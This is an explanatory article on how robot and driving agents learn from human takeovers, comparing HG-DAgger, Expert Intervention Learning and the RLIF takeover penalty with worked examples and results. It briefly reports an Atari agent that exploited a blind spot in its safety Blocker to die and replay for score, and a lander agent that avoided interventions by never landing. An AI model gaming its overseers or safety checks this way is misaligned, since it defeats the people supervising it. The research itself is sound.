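# What a human takeover implies about the agent's preceding actions

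## What happens in a takeover, and what does the learner record?

In learning from interventions, a person watches a robot, car or software agent act while it is still learning its job, and takes the controls when something looks wrong. The machine later trains on the record of the session. The method grew out of imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying a human.

A *takeover* is the moment when the human supervisor decides to take control from the agent. The actions the human then carries out are the *correction*. An *emergency stop* differs from a takeover because it halts the agent without supplying a replacement action, so the learner has nothing to copy.

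A correction shows the learner what to do once something has started to go wrong. It is harder to tell whether the takeover also reveals something about the agent's earlier actions, because the supervisor never graded those actions and let them continue until taking over.

### One supervised run

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes such runs with a real car on a two-lane road. A learned program drove, and its task was to weave between stationary cars that existed only in simulation. A human driver, who could see the simulated cars, had a second steering wheel and set of pedals and left them alone as long as the driving looked safe. When the car headed somewhere the driver judged unsafe, they turned their wheel, which took control away from the program. With sole control, they steered back to a safe stretch of road, then pressed a button to hand the car back. The program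 then drove until the next takeover or the end of the run.

Takeovers of robot arms follow the same sequence but use different switches. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator holds down a trigger on a hand controller to keep control of the arm and releases it to return control to the program.

Supervisors differ in what they can see when they decide whether to take over. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) assumes that the human must decide without seeing the robot's next action, since a robot can hardly check each movement with a person first. The human then reacts to a prediction based on what the robot has done so far. Jiang and colleagues remove part of the guesswork with a headset that draws the arm's planned path over the real workspace, 30 control steps ahead (1.5 seconds at 20 steps per second), so operators can reject a movement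 before it happens. A takeover at a given step may therefore be a response to something the agent did or to something the human expected it to do next, and the step number alone does not show which.

### What the log holds and what it lacks

The simplest log, in the form Korkmaz and Bıyık use, records the state, the robot's action, the human's action and the next state at each time step. The human's action is undefined at steps where nobody intervened.

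Logs used in practice contain more data but have much the same structure. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (Meituan Robotics Team, 2026) describes logs for a two-armed robot that include three camera streams, the measured position of the arms and the commands sent to them. Those commands come from a pair of "leader" arms moved by a human during a correction and from the program the rest of the time, so the log also has to show who was in control. An undated project page, *Stage 0 — DAgger collection (limb)*, lists columns for this: a phase for every tick (autonomous, paused or correcting), a yes-or-no intervention flag, a timestamp, and a number that groups the consecutive steps of one correction. The operator also marks each run as a success or a failure.

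The log can also record the action the agent would have taken while the human was in control. This is optional, because the agent doesn't have to compute actions after losing control. Jiang and colleagues keep their agent running in what they call shadow mode. Every ten steps it produces a new proposal, which the system displays and stores but does not execute. For the states where this happens, the log contains both the human's action and the agent's.

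None of these columns contains the reason for the takeover, so Tesla has to ask drivers for it after each takeover from Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system. Electrek reported that, since a software update in late April 2026, the prompt has stayed on the car's screen until the driver taps Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or records a voice note. The answers are not very reliable because, according to ArenaEV, the preset reasons do not always fit what happened and drivers often pick one at random. Drivers can also clear the prompt by pressing the microphone button twice, which sends Tesla an empty voice note.

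The record also omits the supervisor's standard for intervening, because the flag is the same 0 or 1 whatever the standard. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) told the driver of their one-tenth-scale car to intervene as consistently as possible, based on collision risk and jerky steering. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), the eight participants intervened when they judged that a simulated arm was failing or progressing too slowly. Korkmaz and Bıyık gave their ten participants no instruction on how often to intervene.

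The record also has two less obvious gaps. Kelly and colleagues point out that a human supervisor has sources of information that the program lacks. The cause of a takeover may therefore be something the program's sensors didn't pick up. The flag also records when the human acted, which can be well after the trouble began. For an experiment in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a human annotator reviewed each failed run and marked by hand the first step at which the robot left a normal path in a way that ended in failure.

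Most time steps in a log are usually *non-interventions*, where the supervisor could have taken over but did not. The log contains no human action for these steps and doesn't show whether the supervisor approved, hesitated or was looking elsewhere.

### States, actions and values

The arguments about takeovers use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A *state* is the situation at one time step, such as a robot's position, speed and distance from the wall. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, such as a steering command. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

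After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that may well be zero. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. Designers often *discount* later rewards, which means multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return if γ = 0.99, and the full 1 if γ = 1, which means no discounting.

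The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following a stated policy. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return of following that policy from *s* onwards. Both values depend a good deal on the policy. For example, a swerve towards a wall has a higher action value if a skilled driver takes over afterwards than if the program that swerved keeps driving.

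The learner does not start out knowing any of these values. During training it fits a *critic*, a function (usually a neural network) that estimates action values from recorded steps. The standard method, which Teegavarapu and colleagues use for one of their critics, takes a recorded step with its state *s*, action *a*, reward *r* and next state *s′*, and moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

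where *a′* is an action the current policy would choose in the next state. The target is itself partly an estimate. Over many repetitions, though, a success or failure at the end of a run works its way back to the steps that led there. So does any artificial reward that a designer attaches to a takeover.

### A robot drifting towards a wall

Suppose a small robot has to cross a room and drifts towards a wall on the way. It receives a reward of 1 if it finishes undamaged and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so each value is the chance of finishing undamaged, assuming the best possible driving after the action. The human takes over at step 5.

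| Step | Value of the state | Value of the robot's action | Value of the human's action | Value gap | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | robot |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 | robot |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.08 | robot |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 | robot |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 (proposed only) | 0.55 | 0.35 | human |

The *value gap* is the value of the human's action minus the value of the agent's action in the same state. For steps 1 to 4, the human's action is the one they would have taken if they were in control, and it equals the best action available. At step 5, the human takes over and steers slightly imperfectly, getting 0.55 from a state worth 0.60. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored human corrections against a well-trained reference policy and found that the corrections often fell short of the best available action.

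Up to step 5, the value of the robot's action in each row equals the value of the state in the next row, because the action leads to that state. The robot's chance of finishing undamaged had therefore fallen from 0.95 to 0.60 before the human took over. Of the actions the robot carried out, the one at step 4 lowered that chance the most, and the human did not stop it.

A real log of this run would contain the five states, the robot's four executed actions, a takeover flag for each step (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the human's action at step 5. With shadow mode, it would also contain the robot's proposed action at step 5, but it would still contain none of the values in the table. The log cannot be used to tell whether the human thought step 4 was fine, noticed the drift late, or was waiting to see if the robot would straighten out. Korkmaz and Bıyık list that last habit, waiting until the robot fails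 recoverably, among the things their model of supervisors does not capture.

### HG-DAgger trains on the correction alone

One way to handle this uncertainty is to draw no conclusion about the agent's earlier actions, as in HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger).

A program that trains only on human demonstrations makes small errors, which lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger ones. An earlier method, DAgger, addressed this by letting the program influence which states the car visits and recording the expert's preferred action in those states. Kelly and colleagues argue that this worked badly with human experts because people steer poorly when the car does not reliably respond to their steering. The researchers therefore gave the human full control from takeover to hand-back and kept the human's actions from those stretches.

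In their notation there is a permitted set P, which contains the states the human considers safe. A gate g(x) equals 0 when state *x* is in P and 1 when it is not, and the human drives whenever the gate is 1. Each round of driving adds to the training data only the pairs

(what the program observed, what the human did) for the steps where g(x) = 1.

In the driving experiments, training began with 10,000 human-labelled steps of ordinary demonstration. Five rounds of supervised driving each added about 2,000 more labels, and after every round the program retrained on all the data collected so far. In tests of the real car, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and a policy trained on demonstrations alone had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues consider the on-vehicle data too limited to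 support strong statistical conclusions. Their simulations are better evidence, and in them HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other methods.

Leaving out the agent's part of the run makes sense because an imitation learner copies whatever is in its training set. As *RePO-VLA* (2026) points out, the stretch that led into failure should not count as expert supervision. For the drifting robot, HG-DAgger would store the state at step 5 with the human's steering, plus any recovery steps that followed. It would discard steps 1 to 4, including the whole slide from 0.95 to 0.60.

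HG-DAgger does record one measurement of the agent at each takeover. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the system records how far their outputs disagree, which Kelly and colleagues call doubt. The average of the last quarter of these records becomes the threshold above which a state counts as risky. Simulated cars that started in states below the threshold collided about one-twelfth as often per metre as cars that started above it. But HG-DAgger uses the threshold to assess the finished policy, not to fault the actions that preceded any particular takeover.

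Spencer and colleagues object that a learner trained this way has no incentive to stay out of trouble. It may reproduce the human's recoveries perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. The robot in the example would learn how to turn away from a wall it has nearly reached, but nothing about the drift that took it there. They explain that this omission is so common because the human's criteria for intervening are not explicitly known, which makes the rest of the run hard to use.

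The Meituan Robotics Team still used this method in 2026, keeping only human-controlled segments from successful runs, and compared it with a variant that also trains on the agent's replaced segments as examples of what to avoid. When the task was plugging in an Ethernet cable, the variant did better after every round of data collection and ended at 70% success over 30 trials. This is encouraging for using the discarded steps, but the data contained more information than an ordinary takeover provides. The operator paused the robot near failure, picked an earlier moment in the recording, sent the robot back to it and corrected from there. This marked where the bad stretch began, which the usual takeover flag doesn't record.

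A learner with an ordinary log can use the steps before a takeover only by assuming something about what the takeover meant. Spencer and colleagues take it to mean that the agent's state and action were on the wrong side of a fixed limit (the *acceptability bound*). *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *takeover penalty*, a negative reward for the step just before the takeover. Jiang and colleagues train their agent on the assumption that a human who takes over prefers their own action to the agent's (*implied preference*).

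## Does a takeover mean the agent's behaviour was unacceptable?

Under the acceptability bound, a takeover means by definition that the agent's behaviour was unacceptable. The supervisor has a limit in mind, leaves the agent alone while it stays within the limit and takes over when it doesn't. Every step the supervisor lets pass therefore counts as acceptable. The fullest version of this reading is Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a method Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). A longer article in 2021 added proofs and another experiment.

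### Blocking one action at a time

The reading that a takeover marks unacceptable behaviour is easiest to apply when a human judges each action before it happens. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn Atari games for about four and a half hours, with the games slowed down. The person saw each action the program proposed and could block it, and a safe action was then sent to the game instead. Each pair of state and proposed action was labelled blocked or not blocked. A neural network called the Blocker trained on these labels and then replaced the person for the rest of the program's training.

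The human blocked only catastrophes, meaning actions that are never acceptable, even from a beginner. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian. An action the human allowed could therefore still be a poor one.

The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier Blocker for that game did much worse. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the level, and it eventually found a place at the top of the screen where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker let through one-twentieth as many deaths.

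Blocked actions were also scarce, with only 120 in the Pong data, or about one in every 166 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculated that if the program had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, a human would have needed 110 days to collect that many.

They made the labelling easier by choosing catastrophes that the program could avoid by changing course at the last moment, so that the blocked action was the right one to blame. This doesn't work for every failure. When a program loses a point in Pong, for example, the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

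### The "good enough" region

A takeover often has the same problem, because the agent has usually been acting for a while before the human steps in. EIL deals with this by assuming a simple model of the supervisor and labelling whole stretches of the run.

In the model, a region G contains every pair of state and action that the human considers good enough. While the robot stays in G, the human leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it leaves G, they take over and steer it back. Because G depends on both state and action, the same steering command can be acceptable in the middle of a corridor and unacceptable beside a wall. Spencer and colleagues set this modest standard because a task can often be done in several ways and the user doesn't care which one the robot picks.

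The learner never sees G. It has only the recorded runs, and EIL gives their steps three labels:

- **Good enough:** the agent's steps from the start of the run until shortly before the takeover.
- **Bad:** the agent's steps in a window just before the takeover.
- **Intervention:** the steps the human carried out after taking over.

The first label turns non-intervention into approval.

Labels can overlap. A human may need several steps to bring the robot back to safety, so the designer can also mark the start of the correction as bad. This teaches the learner that the place itself is bad, even though the human took the best way out of it. In the driving test, the supervisor recovered quickly, so the researchers did not use this option.

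The window in that test covered the last 15 steps before the takeover because of how the car plans. At each step the car compares 64 short paths, each 15 steps (about 3 metres) long, picks one, carries out only its first command and then chooses again. A bad place has typically been on the planned path for 15 steps by the time the car reaches it, so the test treats all 15 steps as bad. The human's reaction time mattered less because it was usually much shorter. According to Spencer and colleagues, a badly chosen window does limited harm because performance declines gradually towards that of HG-DAgger, which ignores the agent's steps.

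The window does not fit the model of the supervisor very well. If the human took over the moment the robot left G, nearly all the steps before the takeover would be inside G, and a 15-step window would label many acceptable steps as unacceptable. The labels make sense only if the human steps in late, or if an action can be bad because of where it leads while the human still sees nothing wrong, and the model includes neither possibility.

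### From labels to a score

EIL learns a score Q(s, a) for each action in each state. Here Q is a cost, so higher is worse, and the agent picks the action with the lowest score. Unlike an ordinary action value, this Q does not predict a return. There are no rewards to add up, so nothing ties the score at one step to the score at the next. The labels shape it through three constraints, in which B is a fixed number:

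- Q(s, a) ≤ B for good-enough steps
- Q(s, a) > B for bad steps
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for intervention steps, where *a* is the human's action and *a′* is any other action

Counting broken constraints gives an objective that is hard to minimise, so EIL replaces each constraint with a *hinge loss*. This is zero when the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation:

- good enough: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
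- bad: max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- intervention: the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over all other actions *a′*

The first two make up the *bounds loss*, which uses the timing of the takeover. The last is the *imitation loss*, which uses the human's actions. Training minimises the bounds loss plus λ times the imitation loss, with λ = 1 in the driving test. Without the bounds loss, EIL becomes HG-DAgger.

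The value of B is arbitrary. Adding 7 to every score and to B changes neither which constraints hold nor which action scores lowest in each state. Spencer and colleagues use B = 0. B is different from the human's own limit, which does matter because a stricter human takes over earlier and so produces different labels.

The bounds loss also teaches the learner very little about how good or bad a step is beyond which side of B it falls on. The learner finds a *level set*, the boundary where the score equals B. Spencer and colleagues present this as a strength because a robot needs much less help to find the boundary of "good enough" than to learn the best action everywhere, which would require asking the human everywhere.

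The hinge losses are weaker than the constraints they replace. A score that equals B everywhere violates the strict inequalities but makes all three losses zero, and it is useless because all actions tie. On the car, the score was a weighted sum of features and B was 0, so setting every weight to zero would have produced such a score. Training that starts from a different score may not end at this one, and the car did learn to drive. A margin, such as requiring bad steps to score at least B + 1, would rule out the constant score, but the published losses don't include one.

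### The drifting robot, relabelled

The table below gives the labels for the robot that drifted towards the wall, with a window of two steps and B = 0. It also shows two scores that both satisfy the bounds constraints.

| Step | In control | Label | Constraint | Score based on true risk | Another score that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot | good enough | Q ≤ 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| 2 | robot | good enough | Q ≤ 0 | −0.03 | −4 |
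| 3 | robot | bad | Q > 0 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 4 | robot | bad | Q > 0 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 5 | human | intervention | human's action costs least | – | – |

The risk-based score is the chance of failing to finish undamaged after the robot's action, minus 0.10. The other score wrongly rates step 2 as better than step 1 and step 3 as worse than step 4, so its order is wrong on both sides of the boundary. The bounds loss is zero for both scores, so it does not favour the correct one.

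The labels identify step 4, the most harmful action the robot carried out, which HG-DAgger would throw away. But they depend on the length of the window. With a window of one step, step 3 would count as acceptable, and with a window of three, step 2 would count as bad, although it lowered the robot's chances by only 0.02.

The constraint at step 5 is slightly wrong. It ranks the human's action above every alternative, but slightly better steering was available. A learner that satisfied the constraint would rank the best action below the human's.

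### What yes-or-no feedback can teach

Like HG-DAgger, EIL trains in rounds, and after each one the agent retrains on all the labelled steps so far. Spencer and colleagues adapt a proof from DAgger to show that at least one of the resulting policies has an expected loss of no more than

ε + γ

Here ε is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and the *regret* γ is how much higher the successive policies' average loss was. Under certain conditions on the losses, γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The bound applies to the states the policy itself visits, not just those in human demonstrations.

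The proof also works for each part of the loss separately. With the bounds loss alone, the learner needs only a yes-or-no signal for whether the behaviour was good enough, which an emergency stop would provide. Two of EIL's inventors had already studied this kind of supervision. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019), Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa had a supervisor stop the agent when it left a permitted set of states, which ended the run with no further reward.

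A low bounds loss means that the scores agree with the labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the task. Even the flat score described above has a bounds loss of zero. If no available policy fits the labels well, ε stays large regardless of the number of rounds.

With the imitation loss alone, the guarantee covers only how well the agent copies recoveries. Spencer and colleagues give a counterexample with two forks. Turning right at the first fork is fine. Turning left leads to the second fork, where the human takes over because they consider it a bad place to be, and demonstrates a left turn. An agent that turns left at both forks has an imitation loss of zero because it copies the human perfectly, yet it needs rescuing on every run. An agent that turns right at the first fork also has an imitation loss of zero. The imitation loss can't distinguish these agents because the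 demonstrations never cover the first fork. The bounds loss can, because it counts the steps that lead to a rescue as bad.

### The small-car experiment

The counterexample shows what can go wrong if the agent learns each state separately. A real learner can generalise from recoveries to earlier states, so Spencer and colleagues also compared the methods on their one-tenth-scale car as it learned to take a sharp right turn. The car scored each candidate path on whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, and how far it was from obstacles and from the intended route. Every method started with the same very poor settings and one full demonstration, then ran for 24 rounds of 70 steps. For comparison, they tested behaviour cloning, which trains only on complete human demonstrations.

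| Method | Human-controlled steps needed | Total steps needed | Final jerkiness | Final mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

"Steps needed" means the steps before the car consistently avoided collisions, which behaviour cloning never achieved. HG-DAgger needed 28% fewer human-controlled steps than EIL and half as many steps in total. So learning from the agent's own steps didn't help the car learn to avoid collisions sooner. HG-DAgger's final policy also kept slightly further from obstacles.

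EIL's advantage was smoothness. Its jerkiness, which measures how much the steering angle keeps changing, was 38% lower than that of HG-DAgger, whose car weaved from side to side. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Recoveries are mostly sharp swerves, so a car trained mainly on them learns to swerve. EIL also trains on approved stretches of smooth driving and on bad stretches that ended in a takeover.

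This account is plausible, partly because the driver had been told to treat jerky steering as a reason to take over. The car should therefore have learned from the labels to avoid it, and apparently it did. But the evidence comes from one corner, with a single value for each method and no measure of spread.

EIL's advantage was clearer in the simulations, where it needed fewer human-controlled steps and fewer total steps than any other method to reach a given quality of driving. Spencer and colleagues write that the real-car results corroborate this, but the collision figures do not. The simulated supervisor was also ideal for EIL because it used the same features and the same kind of score as the learner. It intervened exactly when that score crossed a limit, so the acceptability bound was true by construction.

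### Acceptable but useless behaviour

Even if the supervisor is perfectly consistent and every label is correct, the agent learns nothing from the bounds loss about what to do inside the acceptable region. If the drifting robot stayed at its starting point, it would never approach the wall, and it might receive only approvals even though it never crossed the room.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (also one of EIL's inventors) produced this kind of failure in a simulated lunar lander in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026). Their simulated supervisor triggered an emergency stop when the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground and never landed.

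Pronovost and colleagues measure how much a supervisor's stops reveal about the task by taking all the policies that keep stops to a minimum and finding the largest difference in true return between any two of them. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, only the best policy remains and the difference is zero. If the supervisor stops just one bad action in one state, many policies remain, and some may be terrible. They also prove that no fixed rule for choosing among the remaining policies is right for every possible goal, so the choice requires information beyond the stops.

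The paper's own method penalises stops but also keeps the agent close to the policy it had before the supervised runs, which already contains some knowledge of the task. With this method, the lander did land.

The lander test is harder on EIL than the conditions it was designed for, because an emergency stop gives it no correction to learn from. EIL's imitation loss does rank actions, and for the car the features included the distance to the intended route. But corrections begin after something has gone wrong, so the agent learns from them how to get back to the acceptable region and learns much less about which acceptable action is best.

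### Silence as consent

Korkmaz and Bıyık agree that a human who chooses not to intervene considers the robot's actions good enough, but they object that earlier methods, including EIL, don't model why the human stays silent. In their own model, intervening takes effort, and the more effort it takes, the worse an action must be before the human steps in. The human may therefore dislike an action but let it pass because intervening doesn't seem worth the effort.

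A lack of intervention can also mean that the supervisor is still waiting. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled for a while, so part of the stall falls in the stretch of the run that EIL treats as acceptable. The agent can also make a mistake before there is any problem for the supervisor to see. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an action can draw no intervention and still lead to states where intervention is unavoidable.

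In EIL, one mistaken approval can offset several correct bad labels. Suppose the robot takes the same bad action in the same state in ten runs. In nine, the action falls inside the window and is labelled bad, but in the tenth the supervisor isn't looking, so it counts as approved. If the learner scores this action separately from all others, the total hinge loss is lowest when the score is exactly B. Above B, the one approval adds to the loss, and below B, the nine bad labels do. The result would be the same with nine approvals and one bad label. The effect is less exact for a learner with shared features, like the car's, because it combines evidence from many states.

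A learner can avoid this by giving no weight to the absence of a stop. In the simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, a stop counts as −1 and a step without one as 0, so a missed stop weakens the signal but doesn't contradict it. Their method still succeeded in 95% of runs when the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that met its criterion for stopping.

Some recent work on *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, still treats the absence of a takeover as approval. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, mark the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and the robot's other steps as desirable. Steps the human merely let pass get the same code in the data as expert demonstrations. The weighting considerably reduces the effect of this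 labelling. A desirable step counts for more the further the model's current prediction is from the recorded action. The model can already reproduce most of its own recent actions, so those steps have little influence, at least when training begins.

*ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) instead leaves part of the run unjudged when training a failure detector for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. It labels the robot's behaviour as bad from 1.5 seconds before the takeover, to allow for the operator's delay in reacting. It excludes the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover from the detector's training, and treats only earlier moments as fine. A similar scheme for the drifting robot might label step 4 as bad and step 1 as fine, and leave steps 2 and 3 unjudged.

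Adding these labels to a set of hand-made annotations raised the detector's average precision on 24 held-out runs from 0.38 to 0.82. Average precision reaches 1 when a detector ranks every bad moment above every good one. With false alarms on 5% of frames, the detector flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, up from 35%.

This test used takeovers to define "mistakes", so the precision score measures agreement with where the operator intervened, as Sa and colleagues acknowledge. The score is good evidence that the seconds before a takeover look different from normal operation, but much weaker evidence that the robot was behaving unacceptably in those seconds, since an operator who took over too readily but predictably could produce the same score.

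## Should a takeover count as a negative reward?

EIL labels each step by which side of a limit it falls on, but doesn't connect the steps. An action that started the problem can therefore count as acceptable if it came before the window. The takeover penalty connects the steps by giving the agent a fixed negative reward for every takeover, so that the agent learns through reinforcement learning which earlier actions tend to lead to one.

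In RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), Luo and colleagues penalise the agent for takeovers and give it no other reward. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) had already combined a takeover penalty with a reward for the driving task in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, and they trace the penalty back to the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues.

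### A penalty on the step before the takeover

When the human takes over at step *t*, RLIF gives the agent's action at step *t* − 1 a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0, including the human's own steps and the few demonstrations in the initial data. Luo and colleagues then run an existing algorithm, RLPD, unchanged on these labels. RLPD is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, such as those of the human or an earlier version of the agent.

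With a discount of 0.9 and no further takeovers, the robot that drifted towards the wall gets these labels:

| Step | In control | Reward | Return in this run | Value once the robot steers well afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot | 0 | −0.729 | 0 |
| 2 | robot | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | robot | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | robot | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | human | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty belongs to step 4, but it spreads back to the start of the run. Step 1 gets −0.729 although no better action was available there. With the discount of 0.99 used in Luo and colleagues' experiments, the penalty shrinks much more slowly, and an action 50 steps before the penalised one still gets about −0.6.

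Other runs clear the first action. Suppose the robot repeats it in three more runs, steers well afterwards and draws no takeover. The average return of that action is then about −0.18. The critic can clear it even faster, because its target for step 1 is

0 + 0.9 × Q(state at step 2, the action the current policy would choose there)

Once the robot has learned to steer well from step 2, this target is 0, even if the only recorded run through step 1 ended in a takeover. The last column of the table shows the result for each step.

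That column also shows that the critic estimates future takeovers rather than future damage. Step 3 lowered the robot's chance of finishing undamaged from 0.93 to 0.85. Its value still returns to 0 if the robot can recover at step 4 before the human loses patience.

Discounting also means that a run ending in a takeover has a higher return at the start if the takeover comes later. A robot that can't yet avoid the takeover therefore gains something by drifting more slowly.

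Which steps to penalise is a design choice, and later methods have changed it. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot arm to adjust the movements of a fixed policy learned by imitation. It penalises the last three steps before a takeover, with smaller penalties for earlier steps because they are less certain to have contributed. The drifting robot would get −0.05 at step 4, −0.03 at step 3 and −0.018 at step 2. On an easy peg-insertion task, the arm reached 100% success after 8 minutes of training. Without the penalty, it had reached 92% when training stopped at 30 minutes, and it still needed regular help.

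*ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, moves the penalty later, into the correction. Its operators control the robot's whole body through motion capture, and they often hesitate or pull back a hand before they make any progress. If the penalty falls at the start of the takeover, this fumbling counts as part of a clean recovery. In a whiteboard-erasing test, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials when the penalty came after the fumbling and in 10 of 20 when it came at the start of the takeover. The explanation is sensible, but the difference is only three trials.

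### Good timing can make up for a poor correction

RLIF's main attraction is that the human doesn't need to be good at the task. Luo and colleagues argue that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An imitation learner would copy the braking, whereas RLIF penalises the approach to the collision, so the car can learn to avoid the situation.

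In the wall example, EIL ranked the human's imperfect steering at step 5 above every alternative. RLIF just gives it a reward of 0, so the robot can still learn to steer better. RLIF also discourages really bad corrections, because if the human hands back control in a dangerous position and soon has to take over again, the penalty for the second takeover lowers the estimated value of the correction.

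This tolerance matters because real corrections are often poor. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' logs, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the task.

RLIF does need the human to be more likely to take over when the agent is acting badly. Luo and colleagues first checked that the timing of takeovers can be enough to learn from, using a six-by-six grid in which the agent had to follow a particular route. The grid was small enough for a computer to solve the learning problem exactly. After repeated rounds of takeovers, the agent followed the best route from start to goal without ever seeing the true reward.

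They then moved to harder simulations and varied the supervisor's skill and timing separately. Each simulated supervisor had an expert policy that supplied the corrections. "Random" supervisors took over at arbitrary moments. "Value-based" supervisors usually took over when a separate value function rated the expert's action clearly above the agent's. A value-based supervisor could therefore choose good moments to take over even if it drove poorly.

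| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

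The pen results are success rates in per cent. For walking and hopping, a score of 100 matches a reference expert. Expert levels are approximate, and Luo and colleagues list the middle walking expert at 40 rather than 70 in another table.

With value-based takeovers, RLIF did about as well with a bad expert as with a good one on the walker and hopper tasks. HG-DAgger's scores fell steeply as the expert got worse, as one would expect from a method that copies the expert. The weakest expert did hurt RLIF on the pen task, where its success rate fell from 88% to 64%, but that was still far better than the expert's own 10%.

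Timing mattered most when the expert was weak. The agent that learned from the worst walking expert scored 103 with value-based takeovers and 19 with random ones. But random takeovers worked surprisingly well for hopping, possibly because RLIF penalises only the agent's steps, so even random takeovers give the agent some reason to prefer the expert's actions. Results with random takeovers also varied a lot between runs, especially for walking.

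Luo and colleagues state that RLIF is on average two to three times better than the best variants of DAgger, but it is between 1.4 and 2.1 times better by their own averages for these tasks. With the strongest walking expert, a version of HG-DAgger with frequent random takeovers beat RLIF by 113 to 109. The timing of takeovers also differed, so the comparison is not purely between learning methods. In the HG-DAgger column, the expert took over when its action differed enough from the agent's.

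The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm seems to matter too. Luo and colleagues tried IQL, another method that can learn from recorded data, with value-based takeovers. It averaged 43% on the pen task, compared with 78% for RLIF, and scored 38 versus 104 for walking and 27 versus 109 for hopping.

### A poor judge is worse than a poor driver

All the walking results above come from supervisors with a very good value function. Luo and colleagues repeated the task with value functions they trained on data from weaker experts. The supervisor then misjudged more often when the agent was doing badly.

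| Expert who supplied the corrections | Value function from a 10% expert | From a 60% expert | From a 110% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| Middle | 39 | 71 | 100 |
| Weak | 34 | 67 | 103 |

With a weak expert, the score fell from 103 to 34 as the supervisor's judgement got worse. The drop was smaller with a strong expert, although the score of 79 in that case is unreliable because its spread was 50 points. RLIF therefore still needs a supervisor who can recognise bad behaviour, but people who are clumsy with a robot's controls may well be able to do that.

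Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned from camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, and to unfold a cloth by hooking it and pulling. Training started from five imperfect demonstrations. The operator took over by touching a 3D mouse whenever the arm seemed to be doing poorly. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets and computation, the arm inserted the peg in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20.

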